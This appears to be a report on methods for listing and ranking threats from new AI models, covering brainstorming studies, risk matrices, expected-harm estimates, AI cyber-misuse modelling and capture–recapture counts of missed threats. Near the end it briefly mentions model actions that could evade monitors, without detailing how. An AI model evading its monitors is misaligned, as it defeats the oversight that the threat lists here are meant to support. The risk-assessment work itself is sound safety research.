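In *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), students at the University of Amsterdam suggested ways to improve psychology teaching there, then picked their four best ideas. They worked in sets of three, either together or in separate rooms. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility, and the researchers counted an idea as good if it was above average on both. The table uses figures from Rietzschel's dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005).

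| | Together | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per set of three | 27 | 57 |
| Good ideas per set | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Originality of the three favourites | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.94 | 3.69 |
| Feasibility of the three favourites | 3.77 | 3.85 |

In both arrangements, the students' favourite ideas were about as good as the average idea, so they might have done as well by choosing at random. Students who had more good ideas available did not choose better ones. They were still satisfied with their choices.

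Students who worked alone saw only their own ideas, whereas a company would rank a combined list. Rietzschel describes two studies in which people worked alone and later met to choose from their combined ideas. They chose more original ideas than people who had worked together throughout in Putman and Paulus's study, but chose no better in Faure's.

The Amsterdam experiment also tested separating idea generation from selection. Half the sets of students had 30 minutes to generate ideas and then 30 to choose, while the rest had an hour for both. Without the formal break, students working together produced fewer ideas per minute (0.8 instead of 1.3), while those working alone produced more ideas in total, partly because they spent longer generating them. But video recordings showed that all the sets without a formal break still listed ideas first and chose afterwards. The experiment therefore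 compared imposed with voluntary separation, and it can't show what happens when people judge each idea as it comes up.

### Why people choose familiar ideas

Rietzschel's follow-up experiments suggest that people can recognize original ideas but prefer feasible ones. In one, 85 students each chose four ideas from a list of 50. Students told to pick the "best" ideas chose ones with an average originality of 1.96, below the list's average of 2.18, while those told to pick the "most creative" averaged 2.78. The students' own ratings of originality and feasibility agreed closely with those of trained raters, so they weren't just bad at judging ideas. Those who picked creative ideas were less satisfied with their choices.

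Asking for originality and feasibility together did not help in two smaller experiments. In one, some students first crossed out weak ideas instead of marking promising ones. They kept more ideas for the final choice (10 instead of 6), but their final choice was no better. *After the brainstorm*, a later overview (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2009), concluded that using the right selection criteria is essential.

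Originality doesn't make a threat dangerous, and feasibility matters more for a threat than for a suggestion about lectures, because an impossible attack harms nobody. But people may mistake what they can easily picture for what is feasible. If a company asks its staff for the "top threats", they may choose familiar ones that they already know how to test. This risk is only plausible, because the experiments didn't involve threats. A simple precaution is to ask for two shortlists, one of the most dangerous threats and one of severe threats that the company understands poorly. Two shortlists may work better than one with two criteria, because the students chose differently when the question changed, but not when a second criterion was added to the same question.

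### Filters and weighted scores

The rule for combining judgements can also lose a threat. Suppose that a company is comparing three threats, with these invented figures:

| Threat | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Can the company test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| B | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | No |
| C | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | Yes |

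A pass-all filter, such as OpenAI's five criteria for tracked categories, keeps only threats that meet every criterion. If one criterion is that a test for the threat exists, the filter keeps threats A and C but drops B, which accounts for 87% of the expected deaths.

Filters are easy to explain and suit conditions that a threat must meet, such as having some possible route to harm. But each additional criterion is another chance to drop a threat by mistake. If a threat deserves to pass five criteria, and staff independently judge each one with 90% accuracy, the threat has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing all five.

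The company can fairly reply that it can't set a threshold for B without a test, and that B can stay on a research list like OpenAI's until one exists. This division is sensible as long as the company staffs and funds the research list according to how dangerous its threats are, and doesn't treat them as less important because it can't test for them yet.

Weighted scores are more forgiving, because a threat can make up for a low score on one criterion with a high score on another. The company rates each threat from 1 to 5 on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. Here are two possible sets of weights for severity, likelihood and ease of testing:

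| Threat | Severity | Likelihood | Ease of testing | Total with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | Total with weights of 70%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The first set of weights ranks the threats A, C, B, and the second ranks them B, C, A. Both sets look reasonable, so a company could choose its weights after seeing which threats they favour. To prevent this, it should set the weights before anyone scores the list.

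The scores also hide how far apart the threats are. B would kill 1,000 times as many people as A, but it scores only three points more for severity. Scores can avoid this problem if each extra point always means ten times the deaths or ten times the chance. Adding the two scores with equal weights then puts threats in order of expected deaths, because

log(chance × deaths) = log(chance) + log(deaths)

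On such a scale, B would gain three points over A for severity and lose two for likelihood, so it would rank first.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood band and a severity band into a priority. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices for situations with little or no data, which describes most new AI threats. This one includes the three examples:

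| Chance per year | Under 2,000 deaths | 2,000 to 20,000 deaths | Over 20,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5% | Medium (A) | High | High |
| 0.5% to 5% | Low | Medium (C) | High |
| Under 0.5% | Low | Low | Medium (B) |

All three threats are rated "medium", although B's expected deaths are 20 times C's. If the company lowers the first severity boundary from 2,000 deaths to 500, A becomes "high" and B stays "medium". A then outranks B, even though B's expected deaths are ten times A's and neither threat has changed.

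*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that both problems are general. Matrices can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The paper also found that they can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning more likely harms tend to be less severe.

Suppose that likelihood and damage each run from 0 to 1, and that they add up to 0.75 for every threat on the list. A simple matrix rates a threat "medium" if either number is above 0.5 and "low" otherwise. A threat with a likelihood of 0.7 and damage of 0.05 is "medium", with expected damage (likelihood times damage) of 0.035. One with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is "low", but its expected damage is 0.14, four times as much. Every "low" threat on this list has greater expected damage than every "medium" one, so the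 matrix would always be wrong about which of the two is worse, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

AI threats may well follow this pattern, since small frauds are common and catastrophes are rare. But the extreme result depends on the list and on where the matrix's boundaries fall. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's concern on infections from tainted blood transfusions, where data existed to check the matrix. They confirmed the theoretical problem but found it had limited practical effect in this case. They recommended using matrices only to inform decisions.

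Organizations also make avoidable mistakes with matrices. A review of oil industry papers, described in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, found that most had coloured the cells of their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells, which meant "unacceptable", representing less risk than some yellow ones. The information and software company Wolters Kluwer recommends spending less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time mapping how accidents could happen and checking whether the critical controls are reliable.

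### Expected harm

Multiplying the chance of each threat by the deaths it would cause puts B first, A second and C third. This rule uses the actual numbers, so it avoids the problems with bands and points. But somebody has to estimate them. Nobody has seen B happen, and an estimate of 0.1% could easily be 100 times too high. If it were, B would have 10 expected deaths a year and rank last.

The company may not need to know the exact chance of B. B outranks A if that chance is above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, because B's expected deaths then exceed 100. Experts may find it easier to say whether the chance is above this level than to estimate it exactly.

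An uncertain probability should also not be treated as zero. Suppose three equally credible experts put B's chance at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. The average, 0.037%, still gives B more expected deaths (370) than A. But most of that average comes from the highest estimate. Anyone can also push a threat up the ranking by imagining enough deaths, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people means 1,000 expected deaths. The company should therefore ask for a credible route to the harm before it calculates expected deaths.

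Expected harm also leaves out how much a company can do about a threat. If a year's work would halve the chance of A but reduce the chance of B by only 1%, it would save 50 expected lives if spent on A and 10 if spent on B. That is a good reason to spend the year on A, but not to drop B from the list, because research might find a better defence against it.

### Putting numbers on AI risks

Researchers at SaferAI have begun to estimate expected harm from AI. Their pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined one step of a criminal group's cyberattack on a large company, creating and installing working malware. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They described five hacking puzzles that had taken the fastest human teams between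 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked how often the group would succeed with a model that could solve it but nothing harder.

The experts estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Much of this range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought isolated puzzles were a poor guide to real malware, which involves many messy, connected problems. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the task. Still, the exercise turned a vague disagreement about cyber risk into a question that researchers could investigate with an experiment.

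Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. For ransomware against a small business, the researchers estimated that without AI, attackers run their code 50% of the time, then gain higher privileges 70% of the time, then spread through the network 65% of the time. Multiplying these by the chances for the other steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds technically.

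Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI would change the numbers for this scenario. Because this took so much of the experts' time, the researchers had an AI model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. The researchers then ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and combined them. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage.

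The estimates are very uncertain. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. A few extreme outcomes also pulled the humans' average above the range containing the middle half of their simulated outcomes. A tenfold error would be enough to make A and B equal in the invented example. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the models can help compare risks.

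In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the risk, the simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow some attackers down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. Leaving out a few extremely costly outcomes lowers the average, so overconfident experts can make a threat look smaller without claiming that anything has become safer.

This method suits familiar threats better than unfamiliar ones. Murray and colleagues couldn't model every scenario, so they favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed those that seemed unrealistic. The formula also works poorly for attacks that don't happen yet. Their example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no one attempts this today, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero, so somebody has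 to guess a new number instead. The researchers say completely novel threats need a different approach.

### Keeping poorly understood threats in view

One approach is to rate the severity of a threat separately from the evidence for it. Severe threats get tests and safeguards if the evidence is strong, and research if it is weak. If the company combines the two ratings into one score, a catastrophe that nobody has studied can get the same score as a minor problem that everyone understands. The boundaries between ratings are still crude, as in a risk matrix, but they determine what kind of work a threat gets rather than its place in a single ranking.

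The company should also record why it leaves a threat out, because different reasons stop applying at different times:

| Reason for leaving a threat out | What should reopen the decision |
|---|---|
| The harm is too small | Evidence that it can spread or build up |
| There is no credible route to the harm | A model completes a step that seemed out of reach |
| No test exists | Researchers develop a test or find a useful substitute |
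| Another organization is responsible | That organization stops its work or lacks access to the model |

The second column can be the basis for a watch list of threats that don't justify much work yet. Each entry needs an observable trigger for reassessing the threat and a person who checks for that trigger. For example, a company might worry that its AI purchasing agents could buy up a scarce medicine. It could reassess this threat once the agents handle 5% of hospital orders, or if any hospital reports a shortage they helped cause.

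Triggers have to come early enough to be useful. For B, the first incident could kill a million people, so the trigger should be an earlier step, such as a model solving the hardest technical problem in causing the harm. Some threats may give no such warning, and a new model may set off several triggers at once, so the company should also review the list before each major release.

People can use a watch list to avoid deciding about threats. Weak evidence makes this problem worse, because a threat nobody has studied ranks low and so continues to go unstudied. Reserving part of the research budget for such threats would get them studied. The money would be most useful for questions whose answers could change the ranking. For example, learning whether B's chance is above or below 1 in 10,000 would determine whether it outranks A, but learning that A's chance is 9% instead of 10% would not change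 the order. Critics could fairly object that this money might otherwise reduce harms that are already happening. Fixing the share of the budget and setting an end date for each project would limit how much money is diverted.

The company could also check its rankings by choosing some rejected threats at random and asking different people to study them. Suppose it rejected 200 threats, examined 20 of them and found 2 that it should have tracked. Its best estimate would be about 20 wrongly rejected threats in total. With such a small sample, the real number could plausibly be from about 3 to 60, but even a rough estimate would help the company decide whether its ranking needs more work.

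## How could a lab run the two stages, and what would it cost?

By a rough estimate, a company could list and rank the threats from a new model in about 440 hours of staff time. The process below combines methods from several fields rather than describing any company's practice, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

### One process from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to train a model that can work for days without supervision, send email and make payments. A coordinator recruits two teams of five. Each team has a similar mix, such as a biologist, a security engineer, someone from customer support and two outsiders. The hours in this example are guesses.

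| Step | Who does what | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Three people describe the model and its likely uses, and fix the criteria for ranking | 24 |
| Solitary listing | The ten team members write down threats alone | 60 |
| Prompted listing | They work through guide words, incident records and taxonomies, then meet within their teams | 160 |
| Merging | Two people match duplicates | 30 |
| Stopping check | The coordinator estimates how many threats are missing, and four new people look for more | 26 |
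| Ranking | Eight other people score the list, discuss it and score it again | 120 |
| Record | Two people write down why the rankers rejected each threat and what would reopen the decision | 20 |

The total is 440 hours, or 11 working weeks for one person. At $200 an hour, the work would cost $88,000. This excludes building detailed threat models and tests for the chosen threats, which would probably cost much more.

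The description of the model should mention deliberate misuse, accidents, harmful actions by the model itself and harms that build up slowly, but not the company's existing categories, because those could narrow the search.

Each entry describes a threat model in a sentence or two, and nobody removes an entry at this stage. The teams don't see each other's lists until both have finished, and they mark which entries they wrote before seeing any prompts. The stopping check should use only these marked entries, because two teams that read the same taxonomy will copy the same threats from it.

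Two people then independently identify duplicates and compare their results. "An agent pays a fake invoice" and "a fraudster tricks an agent into transferring money" are probably the same threat. "Thousands of agents make small payments that overwhelm a bank's fraud checks" is a different threat, though a hurried reader might file all three under "payment fraud". The original wording should stay in the file so that others can undo a bad merge.

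The rankers did not write the list of threats, so they have no ideas of their own to defend, but they can ask its writers what an entry means. They produce one shortlist of the most dangerous threats and another of severe threats that the company understands poorly. Rejected threats go into the record, and some also go on a watch list, each with an event that would trigger a review. The company reopens the threat list when one of these events occurs, when the model gains a new tool or a new kind of customer, and before each major release.

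### Comparison with the framework of Campos and colleagues

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process with many of the same parts. To identify risks, developers review known risks in the literature and in taxonomies, and testers inside and outside the company do open-ended red-teaming. Developers then turn the risks into step-by-step scenarios ("risk modeling") and prioritize the most severe and probable ones, so some ranking happens during identification.

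Red-teaming can find risks that people would miss without testing the model. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. Developers might assume that a model helps with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, but this one could also learn from files that a user supplies. The two-stage process needs such discoveries too, so red-teamers should add entries to the list once a version of the model exists.

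The framework starts with the literature, while the synthesis starts with private lists. The framework doesn't specify whether people should work alone or together, so a company could add private lists without changing much else.

Under the framework's stricter rule, developers may leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must document the decision. This makes unfamiliar threats less likely to be dropped than a vote by eight rankers would. But the framework also asks for thresholds on measurable warning signs for every risk identified. Together, these rules make each additional entry expensive, so a company could save money by identifying fewer risks. For red-teaming results, Campos and colleagues suggest starting with a quick review and studying a finding more thoroughly as evidence of its importance grows. A company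 could limit the expense by treating the whole list this way.

### Estimating how many threats are missing

For the stopping check, the coordinator needs a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Biologists use capture–recapture estimation for a similar problem, counting the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

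Suppose that one team lists 30 threats, the other lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's threats. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 threats are half of the total, which is therefore 60. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of threats on both. The teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different threats, so about 18 remain.

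A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman works better for short lists:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 59 for the same lists. Neither figure is precise, and Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer to report a range. A standard approximation for this example gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42 to 75, so the teams may have missed between 0 and 33 threats.

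Mistakes in merging duplicates also change the estimate. If the people matching duplicates overlooked two of the 12 shared threats, the simple formula would give a total of 72 threats, with 28 missing. If they wrongly merged three extra pairs, it would give a total of 48, with only 9 missing.

A more serious problem is that the same threats will be easier for both teams to think of. Suppose there are 100 threats. Each team has a 60% chance of listing each of 40 familiar ones, but only a 10% chance of listing each of 60 unfamiliar ones. On average, each team lists 24 + 6 = 30 threats, and the two lists share 40 × 0.6² + 60 × 0.1² = 15. The formula then estimates a total of 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. Together the teams have found 45 threats, so they would conclude that 15 remain, when 55 do.

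A threat that neither team could have thought of doesn't change any number in the formula, so the estimate would still be 60 if there were another 40 such threats.

The same limit applies to lists from AI models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related estimate to judge how much repeated sampling has missed. The paper treats the result as a lower bound that covers only what that sampling process could find. If a company asks a model for threats 1,000 times and the last 200 answers contain nothing new, it has probably exhausted what that model will produce for that question, but not the possible threats.

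The estimate can also be far too high if one team consists of biologists and the other of network engineers, because their lists will have little in common. Specialized teams may still find more threats in total, so choosing teams to get the fullest list can make the estimate less accurate. Giving both teams a similar mix of specialists is a compromise.

The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the missing threats are, either. Eighteen minor variations on phishing would matter less than one overlooked catastrophe. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* estimates the value of missing items separately, by extending a curve of the value found so far. A company could more simply check how many of the last 20 entries reached a shortlist. If several did, it should keep looking.

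### How well the estimate works

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on errors in documents and code. In early uses at Bell Labs, the researchers didn't know the true number of errors, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a better test. Software professionals at NASA had inspected documents that describe what a program should do. Each document had a known number of defects, from 15 to 29. The study grouped the inspectors' results into sets of different sizes and compared each set's estimate with the true count. With two inspectors, the median estimate from the simple formula was about 45% too low. With an error of that size, a lab would estimate 33 threats when there were 60.

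The researchers tried multiplying the estimates by a factor based on past errors. This improved the average but not the estimates for individual documents. Some were still far too low, and others became too high. An AI company would have even less basis for such a correction, since it has no past lists whose true length it knows.

More inspectors helped. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, reported median errors of 5% to 16% with at least four inspectors, using formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. One of these, by the statistician Anne Chao, is

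N = D + f₁² / (2f₂)

where D is the number of different defects found, f₁ is the number that only one person found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two people found. A company with ten private lists could use this formula on the individual lists instead of comparing two teams. If the lists contain 42 different threats, 18 from one person only and 9 from exactly two people, the estimate is 42 + 18² / 18 = 60.

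El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more hopeful about using two people. They simulated 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty, with 1,000 inspections of each, and checked whether the estimated number of defects led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's formula did best. Its accuracy was often below 70%, but in most conditions it beat the usual practice of never inspecting again. Its estimates were too low when the inspectors found few defects in common or when difficulty varied widely, and both conditions seem likely with AI threats.

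The closest precedent comes from British defence procurement. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle. One independent auditor matched the lists halfway through the competition, and another matched them at the end without seeing the first auditor's result.

| | Halfway | End |
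|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 47 |

The estimated total fell partly because the customer dropped some optional features. Excluding those features, the halfway estimate was 68. The second auditor may also have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may have missed the same hazards, and the final estimate of 47 could be too low.

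The comparison was useful even without the estimate. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. The ministry told the winner about some items that might be missing from the winner's list.

The contractors also disagreed on the severity of some of the 35 shared hazards. They gave the same rating to 23, differed by one level on seven, and differed by two or three levels on five. Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, with differences this large, a company shouldn't rely on one person's severity ratings.

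Caseley and colleagues recorded how long the contractors spent on some tasks. Making an initial hazard list, setting safety criteria and writing up the results took 344 and 350 hours. Setting up the full record of hazards took another 165 and 200 hours. These tasks don't match the steps in the AI process exactly, but they suggest that 440 hours is a reasonable order of magnitude, though perhaps too low for two teams.

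Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most software studies had evaluated capture-recapture and few had applied it. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a later application, a system that predicts the total number of bugs from the reports of a crowd of testers.

The estimate is usually too low, so it is a better reason to keep looking than to stop. If it suggests that a third of the threats are missing, and the coordinator has checked for missed duplicates, the teams should keep looking. If it suggests that only two are missing, the teams may still have overlooked many of the same threats. The process therefore includes four new people, and if they add a threat that reaches a shortlist, the company should recruit more.

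The coordinator can also ask the teams how much they think they have missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated how many defects they had found, with a median error of zero. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment, by contrast, were overconfident. Inspectors may learn from later testing how much they usually miss, but people who list AI threats rarely get such feedback.

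### Speculation and paperwork

Critics of a long list can say that speculative threats distract people from serious ones. If each ranker needs five minutes to read and score an entry, which is a rough guess, 50 worthless entries would take eight rankers about 33 hours in total. A lab can spare that time, but the rankers may get tired and choose less carefully. The coordinator can shuffle the entries separately for each ranker so that the same threats don't always come last. Entries that nobody can explain in two sentences can go into the record without being scored.

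The greater danger is that the company will feel obliged to act on every threat it lists. It should state in advance that listing a threat doesn't commit the company to a test or a safeguard. Otherwise, staff will leave out threats that sound expensive to address.

A company could also go through all the steps without learning anything. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management can become "purely performative" unless independent groups check it regularly. Promising wording in a policy can make this hard to see. Stelling and colleagues describe a framework in which one company promised to test for "speculative risks that may or may not be present", but only within categories it had already chosen.

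An auditor can look for signs that the process still affects decisions. The list should include some threats from people outside the safety team, and some entries should lead to new tests. If the list and the tests barely change across three successive models, the company should replace the teams or admit that it is no longer looking for new threats. Campos and colleagues add that managers tend to pass good news upwards and filter out bad news, so the auditor needs to see the original entries as well as the summary.

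### Writing down dangerous ideas

A list of ways to cause mass harm could help an attacker who steals it. Experts would already know many of the threats, but a good list could still save an attacker time, and the unfamiliar entries would be the most useful. No study seems to have measured this risk for internal lists of AI threats.

The listing stage doesn't need much technical detail. An entry such as "A model helps someone alter a known virus to evade a vaccine" is enough to rank the threat without naming the virus, the alteration or the laboratory method. A few specialists can keep those details in a separate file with restricted access. The company should also keep the list out of its models' training data, especially the entries on how a model could evade its monitors.

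Because of secrecy, two specialists may not notice that they have each found half of a threat, and outsiders can't check the ranking. A company could reduce the second problem by publishing the number of entries, their broad types and the reasons for rejecting them, and letting a trusted evaluator read the rest. If an entry is too dangerous to write down even briefly, the person who thought of it should report it privately to a named official. The list can then include a note that a restricted entry exists.

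### Finding time before a release

Five weeks would probably be enough for the whole process, but a company that starts five weeks before a release will be under pressure to skip steps. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk management before the final training run. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company faces less commercial pressure when the release is far away. Only open-ended red-teaming and measurements of the model would have to wait until the model exists.

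The drawback is that people must list threats from a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast some test scores from smaller models, but they may not foresee a new skill or a new way of using the model. They therefore need a short second round after training. If it takes a quarter of the original effort, it will add 110 hours.

A company that releases a model every few months can keep one list of threats and ask people only what has changed. But if the same people update the list each time, they will soon treat it as complete, so two or three newcomers should write their own lists before they see the existing one.

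If there is time for only one step, solitary listing is probably the best choice. It takes 60 hours in the example and needs no meeting, and the brainstorming experiments strongly support it. The company would still have to rank the results, but it could do so roughly and return to them later.

### Alternating between listing and judging

Strict separation may not be the best way to generate ideas. In *Reflection enhances creativity* (2016), Hao, Ku and colleagues asked people to think of original uses for ordinary objects. Partway through, participants either evaluated their earlier ideas in their heads or did an unrelated task. Their later ideas were more original when they had evaluated the earlier ones than when they had done the unrelated task. People judging their own ideas may notice that they have been repeating themselves and try a new direction.

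The timing of outside criticism may matter more. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) asked novice designers to create online advertisements. Some received criticism after each draft, while others made several drafts before receiving any. The second group's advertisements were more varied, got higher ratings from experts and drew more clicks. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* also found that making several prototypes side by side led to more successful designs and wider exploration. Participants were largely unaware of the benefits, as in the brainstorming experiments.

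These experiments support judging ideas in batches more than they support postponing all judgement until the end. In the advertising experiment, designers who made several drafts at once still received criticism before making more. But each designer needed only one good advertisement, so abandoning promising drafts mattered less than it would for a team listing threats.

A lab can combine the two approaches. Each person writes a first batch of threats alone, notes which kinds are missing or over-represented, and then writes a second batch. They can judge their entries as harshly as they like, as long as they don't delete any. Other people would still rank the threats after the lists are complete.

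### What a trial would measure

A company could test the process on its next model. It would randomly assign staff to groups of four and give every group the same description of the model and the same number of hours. Some groups would hold an ordinary meeting, listing and judging threats together. Others would list threats privately and rank them afterwards, and a third set would alternate between listing and ranking in batches.

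Independent experts should merge all the groups' entries into one list and rate them without knowing which group wrote what. The main result would be how many of the highest-rated threats each group had listed, and how many of those it kept after its own ranking. These figures would distinguish threats a group never listed from threats it listed but then ranked too low. The total number of threats listed is a poor measure of success, because a group could raise it by splitting one threat into ten.

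The ratings are still opinions, so the company should also follow up on some of the threats. It could pick 20 highly rated threats that only some groups listed, plus 20 chosen at random from the rest. It could then build quick tests to see which of them the model can help carry out. A year later, it could check the groups' lists against real incidents and the surprises its red-teamers found.

A separate experiment could test whether long lists harm ranking. Half the rankers would receive 40 threats, and the other half would receive the same 40 mixed with 60 more. If the second half were much worse at picking out the most dangerous of the original 40, the company would need a better ranking method before it collected longer lists.

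The size of the trial depends on how large the effect is. If the difference between two methods is twice the usual variation between groups, a trial with about six groups per method would probably detect it. With three methods and four people per group, that means 72 people. If the difference only equals the usual variation, the trial needs about 17 groups per method, or 204 people. Few companies could spare so many specialists, but several companies and government institutes could run the same trial and combine their results.
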